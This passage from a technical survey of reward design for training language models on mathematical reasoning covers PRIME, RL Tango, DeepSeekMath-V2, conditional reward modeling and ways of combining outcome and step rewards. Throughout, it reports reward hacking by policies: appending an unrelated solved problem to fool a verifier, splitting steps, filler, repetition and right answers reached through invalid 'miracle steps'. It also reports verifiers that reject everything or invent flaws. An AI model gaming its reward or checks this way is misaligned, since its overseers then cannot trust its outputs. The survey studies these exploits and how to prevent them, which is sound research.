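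Rewarding the policy with the explaining verifier produced better results than rewarding it with known answers on all six benchmarks, although the lead on each year's AIME was a single problem out of 30. With 16 sampled solutions per problem, the averages were 45.2% for the verifier and 41.4% for known answers, so the lead does not depend on one lucky answer per problem. Random rewards, used as a control, produced no improvement. But the verifier had twice as many parameters as the policy and had learned from the judgments of a still larger model. The policy may have benefited from that extra knowledge, so the result does not show that known answers are generally the weaker reward.

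The evidence also comes from a single model family. Qwen models wrote the solutions, judged them and served as both verifier and policy, and the policy had first learned to imitate solutions from another Qwen model. The verifier therefore scored text similar to its training data. By contrast, Snell and colleagues found that a verifier trained on solutions from GPT-4 was easy to exploit when it scored solutions from PaLM 2. The experiments support the claim that repeated checking can replace known answers for Qwen models on mathematics, but not yet for language models in general.

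### The appended problem

Because the verifier read the whole response, it was vulnerable to the exploit mentioned earlier, in which the policy fails the given problem and appends a different one with its solution. In one example, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop, and the right answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and repeated that calculation. The verifier gave the response a reward of 1.0, apparently because it judged the appended problem instead of the given one.

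Both step-level verifiers gave an average reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to near zero. The verdict-only verifier lasted until about update 400 and then failed suddenly. Explaining each step therefore gave no protection against this exploit.

Rahman and colleagues stopped it with format rules. A response earns nothing unless it has

- exactly one pair of answer tags
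- exactly one boxed result
- no text after the answer.

All the accuracy figures above come from runs with these rules. A simple program enforces the rules, so they work even when the verifier is wrong, but they cover only the patterns they describe. For example, step splitting still appeared under the same rules when the researchers added step scores to the reward.

They also tried using a vote directly as the reward, treating the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. This worked about as well as training with known answers for about 150 updates, but then training collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting is safer for making labels in advance, when the policy cannot influence the result.

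### PRIME: a verifier refreshed from final answers

Retraining the verifier during reinforcement learning would keep its training data matched to the policy's changing output, but it requires new step labels, which take a lot of work to produce. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that estimating step labels with rollouts takes about ten times as many generated solutions as labelling only final answers. Their method, PRIME, derives step rewards from final-answer labels alone.

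PRIME uses two language models that start as identical copies. The reference model stays fixed, and training changes the other one, the verifier. The reward for token t is

r_t = β × log( verifier's probability of token t / reference model's probability of token t )

Both probabilities depend on the question and the earlier tokens, and β is a constant. Because logarithms add, the token rewards sum to β times the log-ratio for the whole response. Training raises this total for responses with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested such verifiers in best-of-N and found that adding step labels did not improve them further.

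Suppose the policy has reached "60 − 18 =" in the egg problem. The reference model gives 42 a probability of 0.70 and 48 a probability of 0.20, while the trained verifier gives them 0.85 and 0.05. With β = 1, writing 42 earns a reward of log(0.85/0.70) = 0.19 and writing 48 earns log(0.05/0.20) = −1.39. A phrase that is equally common in right and wrong responses is not evidence of correctness, so nothing in training pushes its reward far from zero.

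During reinforcement learning, a program labels each response in a new batch right or wrong by its final answer, and PRIME updates the verifier on those responses before the next batch. If the policy finds a phrase that scores well but leads to wrong answers, the next updates lower the phrase's reward. These updates do not protect against repetition or faulty reasoning in responses that end correctly, because those responses are labeled right.

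PRIME, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 41.0% across reasoning benchmarks after 240 updates, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. Cui and colleagues also compared updated verifiers with one trained beforehand and concluded that updating the verifier is key to PRIME's success. PRIME needs a way to check final answers, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME applies only to tasks whose outcome is either right or wrong.

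### RL Tango: training the policy and verifier together

*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also updates the verifier during training, but its verifier is generative. It marks each step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the solution. The verifier receives no step labels. Its reward depends mainly on whether the verdict matches the known correctness of the final answer, with a smaller part for following the format. The policy gets three updates for each verifier update.

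The verifier can exploit its own reward. Early in training, most solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. The researchers prevented this by giving more weight to right or wrong solutions, whichever were rarer.

RL Tango gives its policy an outcome reward based on known answers, along with step rewards. Rahman and colleagues later tested these step rewards as Global Step-Reward, fixing their weight at 20% of the advantage, and the policy merged its solution into one step. With GRPO, RL Tango starts the weight at 10% and lowers it to 0.1% to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. Its stability may therefore owe as much to this schedule as to the updated verifier.

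After 200 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with outcome rewards alone. In a longer run of 300 updates, it reached 49.5%, compared with 44.8% for a PRIME model that Zha and colleagues trained and tested themselves. The final verifier was useful even though it scored only 43.9 on ProcessBench, well below Rahman and colleagues' verifiers.

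The test against a frozen verifier used a much simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as both policy and verifier. With the verifier frozen, accuracy did not improve for the first 20 updates. It rose once the outcome reward had more weight, but ended lower than with outcome rewards alone. Training the policy and verifier together gave the best accuracy. With only the policy frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving.

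This frozen verifier gave inaccurate feedback from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a poor verifier misleads training, but not that a good verifier becomes exploitable if nobody updates it.

Zha and colleagues also argue that a generative verifier is harder to exploit because its judgments vary from sample to sample. But training responds to the average reward, and random variation does not lower that average for a response that usually fools the verifier. The appended problems show that a generative verifier can fail consistently.

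Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and an evaluator trained together can converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Known answers limit this risk in PRIME and RL Tango because neither model can change them. However, these answers do not catch reasoning errors that do not affect the final answer.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the verifier's criticisms

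Proofs often have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores the whole proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The verifier does not score individual steps, but its list of problems serves a similar purpose.

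The verifier first learned from experts' scores. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, provided it followed the required format. The verifier could exploit this by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw it reported. To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented criticism now earns little or nothing.

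The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose judgment was part of the training reward, so they were likely to rise even if the criticisms improved less than the ratings suggest.

The policy writes a proof and an assessment of it. Its reward is

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × rating of its assessment

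The table gives the reward if the meta-verifier fully approves the assessment.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model always earns a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and a higher one still for correcting it. Before this training, it tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

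As the policy improves, its errors become harder to find, so Shao and colleagues also retrain the verifier on new proofs. The verifier writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks those that report a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

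The rule can catch subtle errors that ScalePRM's majority vote would usually miss. If each of 16 checks has a 20% chance of detecting an error, a majority will detect it less than 0.2% of the time, but at least one will detect it 97% of the time. Acting on a few checks would normally cause many false alarms, so the meta-verifier has to confirm each criticism.

The final model also served as its own verifier in a large search. For each problem it began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the highest-scored proofs:

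- International Mathematical Olympiad 2025: five of six problems solved
- China Mathematical Olympiad 2024: four of six solved, with partial credit on another
- Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition: 118 of 120 points, when the best human score was 90

The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and for the others the model usually identified the real faults. Although 24 problems is a small sample, the evidence is strong because the search selected heavily for proofs that passed the verifier, and independent experts still agreed with the result. The competition results do not show how much the meta-verifier contributed, since the final system also used repeated retraining and far more computation.

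### Conditional reward modeling

Most step-level verifiers learn to classify each step, and a separate formula then combines the scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the combination into the verifier's training. Their method, conditional reward modeling (CRM), predicts h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that it was still reachable before. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is then

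S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For a finished solution with T steps, S(T) is the predicted probability of a right answer. The reward for each step is

r_t = log(1 − h(t))

so the rewards add up to log S(T). The table applies this to the wrong egg solution, with invented values of h.

| Step | h(t) | S(t) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 60 eggs | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 2. 48 eggs left | 0.80 | 0.19 | −1.61 |
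| 3. 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| 4. 8 packs | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

Training raises S(T) for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong answers. For solutions with wrong answers, it also raises the probability that the verifier assigns to the labelled position of the first error. The total predicts the outcome, so scores should have the same meaning across solutions and problems.

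Rewards are never positive, so extra steps cannot raise the total. The formula uses potential-based shaping with log S(t) as the potential, except that the potential of a finished solution depends on its quality instead of being fixed. Without an outcome reward, the policy therefore maximizes only the verifier's prediction, and any error in that prediction can still mislead it.

Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with other verifiers trained on the same Math-Shepherd data, including PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a solution. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. The best-of-N columns use 3-billion-parameter verifiers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, and the beam-search columns use 7-billion-parameter verifiers with Qwen2.5-3B.

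| Verifier | Best of 8 | Best of 128 | Beam search, 4 samples | Beam search, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes only | 51.6% | 49.2% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary step-level | 54.2% | 54.6% | 52.1% | 60.1% |
| PQM | 53.2% | 55.8% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| Implicit, without updates | 52.4% | 53.0% | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| CRM | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.1% | 64.1% |

CRM leads by only 0.8 points, or four problems, in best-of-128, but its lead in beam search is clearer. With Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and verifier, the beam-search lead disappeared at 100 samples, where CRM scored 41.0% and PQM scored 41.3%.

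The implicit verifier uses the same kind of log-ratio as PRIME but stays fixed. With the Llama model, its beam-search accuracy fell from 38.7% with 8 samples to 34.1% with 100. Implicit rewards are therefore not robust on their own. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that PRIME depends on its updates.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that more precise step labels prevented over-optimization against CRM. When they trained it on final answers alone, accuracy fell from 47.0% at N = 8 samples to 38.2% at N = 128. When they also marked the first error in a tenth of the wrong solutions, accuracy still fell, from 52.4% to 47.6%. When they marked it in every wrong solution, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

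### Conditional rewards in training

For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each reward. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from their separate results.

| Reward | Uses known answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-level verifier | no | 36.9% |
| PURE | no | 42.2% |
| CRM | no | 48.5% |
| Outcome reward only | yes | 43.7% |
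| PRIME | yes | 44.5% |
| CRM and outcome reward | yes | 49.7% |

Part of CRM's lead comes from AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems without known answers and 10 with them. Without that benchmark, its lead over the outcome reward falls from 4.9 points to 3.2.

With the ordinary verifier and PQM, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy wrote long, repetitive responses. CRM's training stayed stable. The formula alone does not explain this, because non-positive rewards could encourage the policy to stop early. A single opening line with h = 0.01 would lose only 0.01, less than almost any full solution. When the researchers used the logarithm of the ordinary verifier's scores as the reward, responses became very short, and average accuracy was about 35%. Replacing log(1 − h) with 1 − h in CRM also led to reward hacking, with an average accuracy of about 37%. CRM seems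 to need both the trained probabilities and the logarithm.

This is some of the best evidence that a fixed discriminative verifier can provide the only reward without a collapse. But it comes from one policy, and the replication of PURE showed that the same verifier can work with one policy and fail with another.

### Ensembles and adversarial examples

An ensemble combines the scores of several verifiers, for example by taking the lowest, so that an exploit has to work on all of them. If three verifiers each accept 20% of wrong solutions and their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.8%, but if they make the same mistakes, they still accept 20%. Verifiers trained on similar data probably share many mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in a 2023 study, cited in *RL Tango*, that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

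The evidence on step-level verifiers concerns repeated judgments from one model. Taking 16 votes improved ScalePRM's training labels, and DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 checks remained reliable in a large search. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes a related method, AURORA, which produces reward signals by combining judgments from several prompts and adding a reverse check. Repeated sampling only catches errors that the model detects at least some of the time. Separately trained verifiers could catch more of the errors that one model always misses, but none of these experiments used an ensemble of them as a training reward.

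Adversarial training would teach a verifier to reject text found or designed to fool it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* proposes a milder version called PRISM, which needs no new human labels. It trains the verifier to rank good steps above bad ones and adds hard negatives, which are bad steps that are difficult to tell from good ones. The paper also argues for judging verifiers by how well policies learn from them. Hard negatives address verifiers' tendency to accept plausible wrong steps, but they may not resemble the one-line responses, repeated text or appended problems that policies learn to produce in training.

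PRIME, RL Tango and DeepSeekMath-V2 come closer to adversarial training because they train their verifiers on outputs from the policy being optimized against those verifiers. This approach depends on labelling the outputs correctly. PRIME and RL Tango label them using known answers, while DeepSeekMath-V2 uses repeated checks and a meta-verifier, which could miss the same errors as the verifier.

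## Final-answer checking, alone and combined with step scores

When the right answer to a problem is known, training can use an outcome reward alone, without a learned verifier. A padded solution then gets no reward unless it reaches the right answer. But every solution that reaches the right answer gets the same reward, even if it relies on a guess or an invalid argument.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used outcome rewards

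In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released reasoning models trained mainly this way. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gave equal weight to a right answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3, with GRPO for 10,400 updates, using 16 solutions to each of 32 questions per update. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. The solutions grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek did not directly reward either behavior.

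DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether those models scored steps or whole solutions. They had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and retraining the models would have added cost and complexity. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons for abandoning step-level verifiers after an early attempt:

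- A fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search and dropped it, partly because the value model that guides the search was hard to train, so the policy could not keep improving through search.

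These reasons come from experience, not from a controlled comparison. "Inevitably" is also too strong, since some later runs with fixed verifiers did not collapse. But DeepSeek met the same problem when it used learned reward models for general tasks such as writing. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final training stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Outcome rewards had a drawback too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-R1's training added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

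### Practice in 2026

Outcome rewards still dominate published work. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the typical reward as zero for every intermediate step, with a single reward at the end. They also find that most methods don't use a critic, a second model that predicts future reward during a solution. Their survey covers research papers and openly released models, so it is only indirect evidence about the rewards leading laboratories use for closed models.

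Later work has returned to both of the ideas DeepSeek abandoned. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search in training but bases the values of partial solutions on outcome rewards. DeepSeek itself used a learned verifier again for the proofs of DeepSeekMath-V2. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that step-level verifiers often beat outcome-trained ones for selection and search, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better.

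### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the weakness of outcome rewards in a formula. Let v be the probability that the policy reasons validly, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, then

expected reward = v + ε × (1 − v)

Training can raise reward by making the policy reason validly more often or by raising ε, for example by making the policy better at guessing. Invalid reasoning produces a larger share of the right answers on hard questions, where v is low. With ε = 0.05, that share is 1% when v is 0.8 and 31% when v is 0.1. In 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of the solutions with right answers.

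In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how such solutions arise. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with outcome rewards, and four annotators studied its solutions to 170 problems. The table shows the types of invalid reasoning the annotators found behind correct answers.

| Type | What the solution does | Count |
|---|---|---|
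| Neglected precondition | Divides by x, for example, without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses a wrong method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | States the right result without deriving it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes, for example, that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
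| Irrelevant error | Makes a mistake that does not affect the answer | 15 |

In one miracle step, a wrong equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the right answer, 73. To test whether the model could produce such answers from memory, Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of invalid reasoning. They suspect that the model memorized answers before reinforcement learning, though they note that the evidence is only correlational.

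Stronger models also reached right answers through invalid reasoning. On 32 problems where all of the small model's right answers had used invalid reasoning, annotators found invalid reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were selected, and o4-mini's very short solutions were hard to judge.

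### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues studied newer models and more subjects. They counted shortcuts, where a solution uses guessing, numerical search or a formula recalled without derivation instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. A panel of three language models judged the solutions, and no model judged its own.

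The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. These shares include solutions with wrong answers. The next table counts only right answers to competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems, for seven of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers that used a shortcut |
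|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Some shortcuts are valid arguments. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size from the sixth root, then tests nearby primes until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer. Rewarding such a solution for its correct answer does no harm. Because the shortcut rates include solutions like this, they overstate how often the reasoning is unsound.

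Compared with experts' labels on 300 solutions, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their measured shortcut rates as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But with the same error rates, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%, because false alarms on the many clean solutions would outnumber the misses. False alarms must be rarer on easy problems, where the measured rate was 2.2%, so whether the panel overstates or understates the true rate probably depends on difficulty.

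The researchers then told three of the strongest models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and used no shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts that the models could not replace with a derivation.

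### Rewarding reasoning against a rubric

To discourage invalid reasoning during training, Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with requirements such as justifying each link between steps. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to score solutions against these rubrics.

This model was better than an existing step-level verifier at identifying right answers reached by invalid reasoning, with an F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.38. After 200 updates, the policy's solutions contained 71% fewer miracle steps than those of a policy trained on outcomes. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one right and soundly reasoned solution among 1,024 samples rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

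Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the training data and judged which final solutions were sound, so its repeated errors could have inflated the result. A comparison with human judgments found that Gemini's judgments did not favor the rubric-trained policy. However, 17.6% of the solutions that the reward model gave full marks contained invalid reasoning. The reward model also stayed fixed during training, so the policy could have learned to exploit it in a longer run.

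Solutions grew longer under the rubric reward. Mang and colleagues argue that this was not reward hacking, because longer solutions were less often sound. That correlation does not settle the question, because if the model were exploiting length, longer solutions would earn higher rewards regardless of how often they were sound.

### Five ways to combine answers and step scores

The following table applies several reward formulas to four invented solutions. The weighted mean is λ × (average step score) + (1 − λ) × (outcome reward). The gated reward adds the average step score only if the answer is right. The prefix reward gives a wrong solution 0.5 for the part before its first detected error.

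| Solution | Average step score | Outcome only | Weighted mean, λ = 0.5 | Weighted mean, λ = 0.8 | Gated | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.90 | 1 |
| Right, invalid reasoning | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Wrong, error halfway | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.5, then 0 |
| Wrong, plausible filler | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.5 throughout |

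The two remaining methods do not fit in the table. One supplies known answers for only some of the problems, and the other uses step scores to choose which solutions to train on.

### Adding the two rewards

Adding the outcome and step scores is the simplest way to combine them and remains common outside mathematics. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trains data-analysis agents with the weighted mean. If the verifier's score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces that score. This changes the reward only slightly in a long solution, by at most 0.05 with λ = 0.5 and ten steps.

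If step scores lie between 0 and 1, a λ of 0.5 or less ensures that no wrong solution gets a higher reward than a right one. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) likewise recommends that the outcome dominate, and by default gives no step reward after the first error. But in a group where every solution fails, step scores alone determine which one training reinforces, which in the table would be the plausible filler.

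An experiment on code shows that a reasoning reward can rise without improving performance even when the outcome reward dominates. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with rewards for correct format, passing all tests and reasoning quality. A learned model scored the reasoning as a whole from 0 to 1, so a well-formatted program that failed the tests could never earn more than a well-formatted one that passed. Even so, the reasoning reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates while performance on coding problems stagnated.

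Plausible filler therefore remains an exploit, especially on problems that the policy rarely solves. Averaging also leaves the incentive to split correct steps.

### Known answers for a tenth of the problems

In their PURE experiments, Cheng and colleagues also added the two signals, but supplied answers for only about 800 of 8,000 problems. The advantage at token t is

(outcome reward − average outcome reward of the other solutions) + (step return at t − baseline)

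The step return comes from the worst step, as described earlier. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks. The runs that used only outcome rewards had answers for all 8,000 problems.

| Policy | Step scores only | Outcome rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

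The 53.3% depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC 2023, where training with the combined reward led to 33 correct answers out of 40 and training with each of the other rewards led to 24. Without that benchmark, the three averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%. The benefit does not come from AMC 2023 alone, because for the other two policies the combined reward still leads outcome rewards by more than three points without it.

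The known answers also prevented the nearly empty outputs that ended the runs with step scores only. A policy cannot tell which problems have known answers, so an empty output risks losing the outcome reward. This protection has a limit. Suppose answers are known for a share q of the problems, the policy solves a share p of them, and an exploit adds g to the step reward but gives up the right answer. The exploit loses reward on average only if

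q × p > g

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.8, known answers deter only exploits that gain less than 0.08.

Repetition remains an exploit because a repetitive solution can still reach the right answer. In the run with doubled step scores described earlier, repetition did no harm as long as it appeared only in wrong solutions. The collapse began at update 361, when the answer checker first accepted highly repetitive solutions and they earned the full outcome reward.

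### Paying step rewards only for right answers

Gating removes the reward for filler in failed solutions. Fan and colleagues, who first released their method as Posterior-GRPO, use

reward = format + outcome + (reasoning score if the program passes all tests, otherwise 0)

SWAP, the length-penalty method described earlier, also pays its step rewards only when the answer is right.

The gate worked better than addition and better than a softer version that multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. The Qwen coding model averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks with the gate, compared with 54.9% with outcome and format rewards alone, and used 23.4% fewer tokens on one of those benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over three mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 51.5%. Its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 83.0%, and part of the gain came from two more correct answers on AIME 2024.

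The gate still allows the policy to exploit the verifier in solutions that reach the right answer. When every solution in a group does so, only the reasoning scores separate them. GRPO magnifies small differences in these scores, as it did with step splitting, so a phrase that raises the score slightly can have a strong effect on training. A right answer with invalid reasoning also gets a higher reward than any wrong answer.

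### The web agent that filled in forms

A gate can also remove the signal a policy needs to start learning. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) discusses agents that complete web forms. The task has obvious intermediate steps, such as opening the page, filling in the fields and reaching the review screen. If each filled field earns a reward, the model learns to fill in fields repeatedly without submitting the form.

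A strict gate prevents this by rewarding these steps only after a successful submission. But a new policy almost never succeeds. If it submits the form correctly once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will include a success. In the rest, every attempt earns zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Verma's remedy is to apply different conditions to different rewards:

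- Rewards for valid commands and penalties for unsafe or repeated actions always apply.
- Rewards for progress apply when a program confirms that the fields contain the correct values.
- Rewards for efficiency apply only after confirmed progress or success.

The gate can be gradual at first and become strict once the policy sometimes succeeds. Verma presents this as design advice, not a measured comparison. A gradual gate needs a program that can check partial progress. Such a program can check a website's state, but a half-finished mathematical argument usually needs a learned verifier, which the policy can exploit.

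### Using step scores to filter training samples

Ye and colleagues keep step scores out of the reward entirely. Their method, PROF, generates more solutions than it needs and uses the scores to decide which to keep. It gives each solution a consistency score of

(average step score − penalty) × outcome

The outcome reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. A penalty on solutions with only one step or too many steps discourages merging steps or splitting them excessively. PROF keeps the correct solutions with the highest consistency scores, balances the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and then trains with outcome rewards alone. One version picks the incorrect solutions at random.

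When PROF dropped the lower-scored half of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct solutions, it removed 65.88% of the ones with flawed reasoning. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the verifier helped only moderately. The flawed share of the remaining correct solutions fell from 26% to about 18%. Ye and colleagues report that PROF improved accuracy and reasoning more than using outcome rewards alone or adding step scores to them, and that it led by almost two points when the comparison methods used the same computation.

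Filtering weakens exploits but does not remove them. A solution's reward cannot exceed 1, however high its step scores, but solutions in a style the verifier overrates pass the filter more often, so training still reinforces that style. The policy can also raise its average step score by splitting steps, as long as it stays below the limit.

### Penalizing only what follows the first error

An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, including the correct ones. *Save the Good Prefix* uses the verifier only to find the first error. Before the algorithm subtracts the group average, each token's return is

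- 1 in a right solution
- α before the first error in a wrong solution, with α between 0 and 1
- 0 from the first error onward.

For more capable policies, the method also prevents the advantage of the correct part from becoming negative.

Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct part made up 34% of the reasoning on average. The researchers also had a policy make 32 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, then continue 32 times from the correct part of each failed attempt. For eight of the 30 problems, the original attempts all failed but at least one continuation succeeded. These successes may be due to the extra attempts rather than the correct beginnings, because a problem could receive up to 1,024 continuations after only 32 original attempts.

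Unlike gating, the method gives a useful signal even when every solution fails. In a simplified model of a hard problem with H steps, the researchers prove that training with outcome rewards needs at least about 2^H/H samples, while their method needs at most about H. For H = 20, that is roughly 52,000 samples compared with 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report that policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached higher accuracy with this method than with outcome rewards or earlier mixed rewards.

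Wrong solutions can earn reward again, so filler is again an exploit. A policy can write harmless introductory steps before failing and earn α for all of them. It can also still split steps to isolate an error, although leaving the end of the correct part unrewarded reduces this. Right answers with invalid reasoning still earn the full reward.

### Do step scores help once answers are known?

Most studies that combine final-answer checks with step scores report a gain over outcome rewards alone. The average gain is about three to six points for PURE, ReCode, PRIME and conditional reward modeling. Clip and Delta added at most about two points and sometimes nothing, but their tests used a weaker policy and verifier. DeepSeek's experience is evidence against using step scores at all.

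Differences between experimental setups can be larger than these gains. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 71.8% of MATH-500 problems correctly before training, while Fan and colleagues report 46.9% for the same model. After training on outcomes, the model reached 79.4% in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and 83.0% in Fan and colleagues'. That 83.0% is slightly higher than the 82.6% that Cheng and colleagues reached with both signals, though Fan and colleagues used more training problems. A gain is therefore meaningful only when the same team runs both methods with the same data and settings.

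Even within one study, small benchmarks and the choice of which saved model to report can distort the comparison. One problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues saved a model every 50 updates and reported the best one, which gives ten to twenty chances for a lucky result. They did this for all three rewards, but it still favors runs whose accuracy fluctuates more, and it hides any later collapse.

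Step scores probably help small policies in short runs, since several teams found gains with different methods and PURE also learned faster. It is still unclear whether they help large models in long runs. The policies in these studies had at most 9 billion parameters, and PURE trained for 500 to 1,000 updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates with the same number of solutions per update, so exploits had far more time to emerge. PURE's exploits appeared at updates 270 and 361, so a run of 250 updates would have missed both.

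Final-answer accuracy also doesn't capture everything step scores can add. A policy that replaces lucky guesses with sound derivations may score no higher on a benchmark that checks only answers, and most of these studies did not measure whether the reasoning became more valid.

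## Formal proof checkers as step-level verifiers

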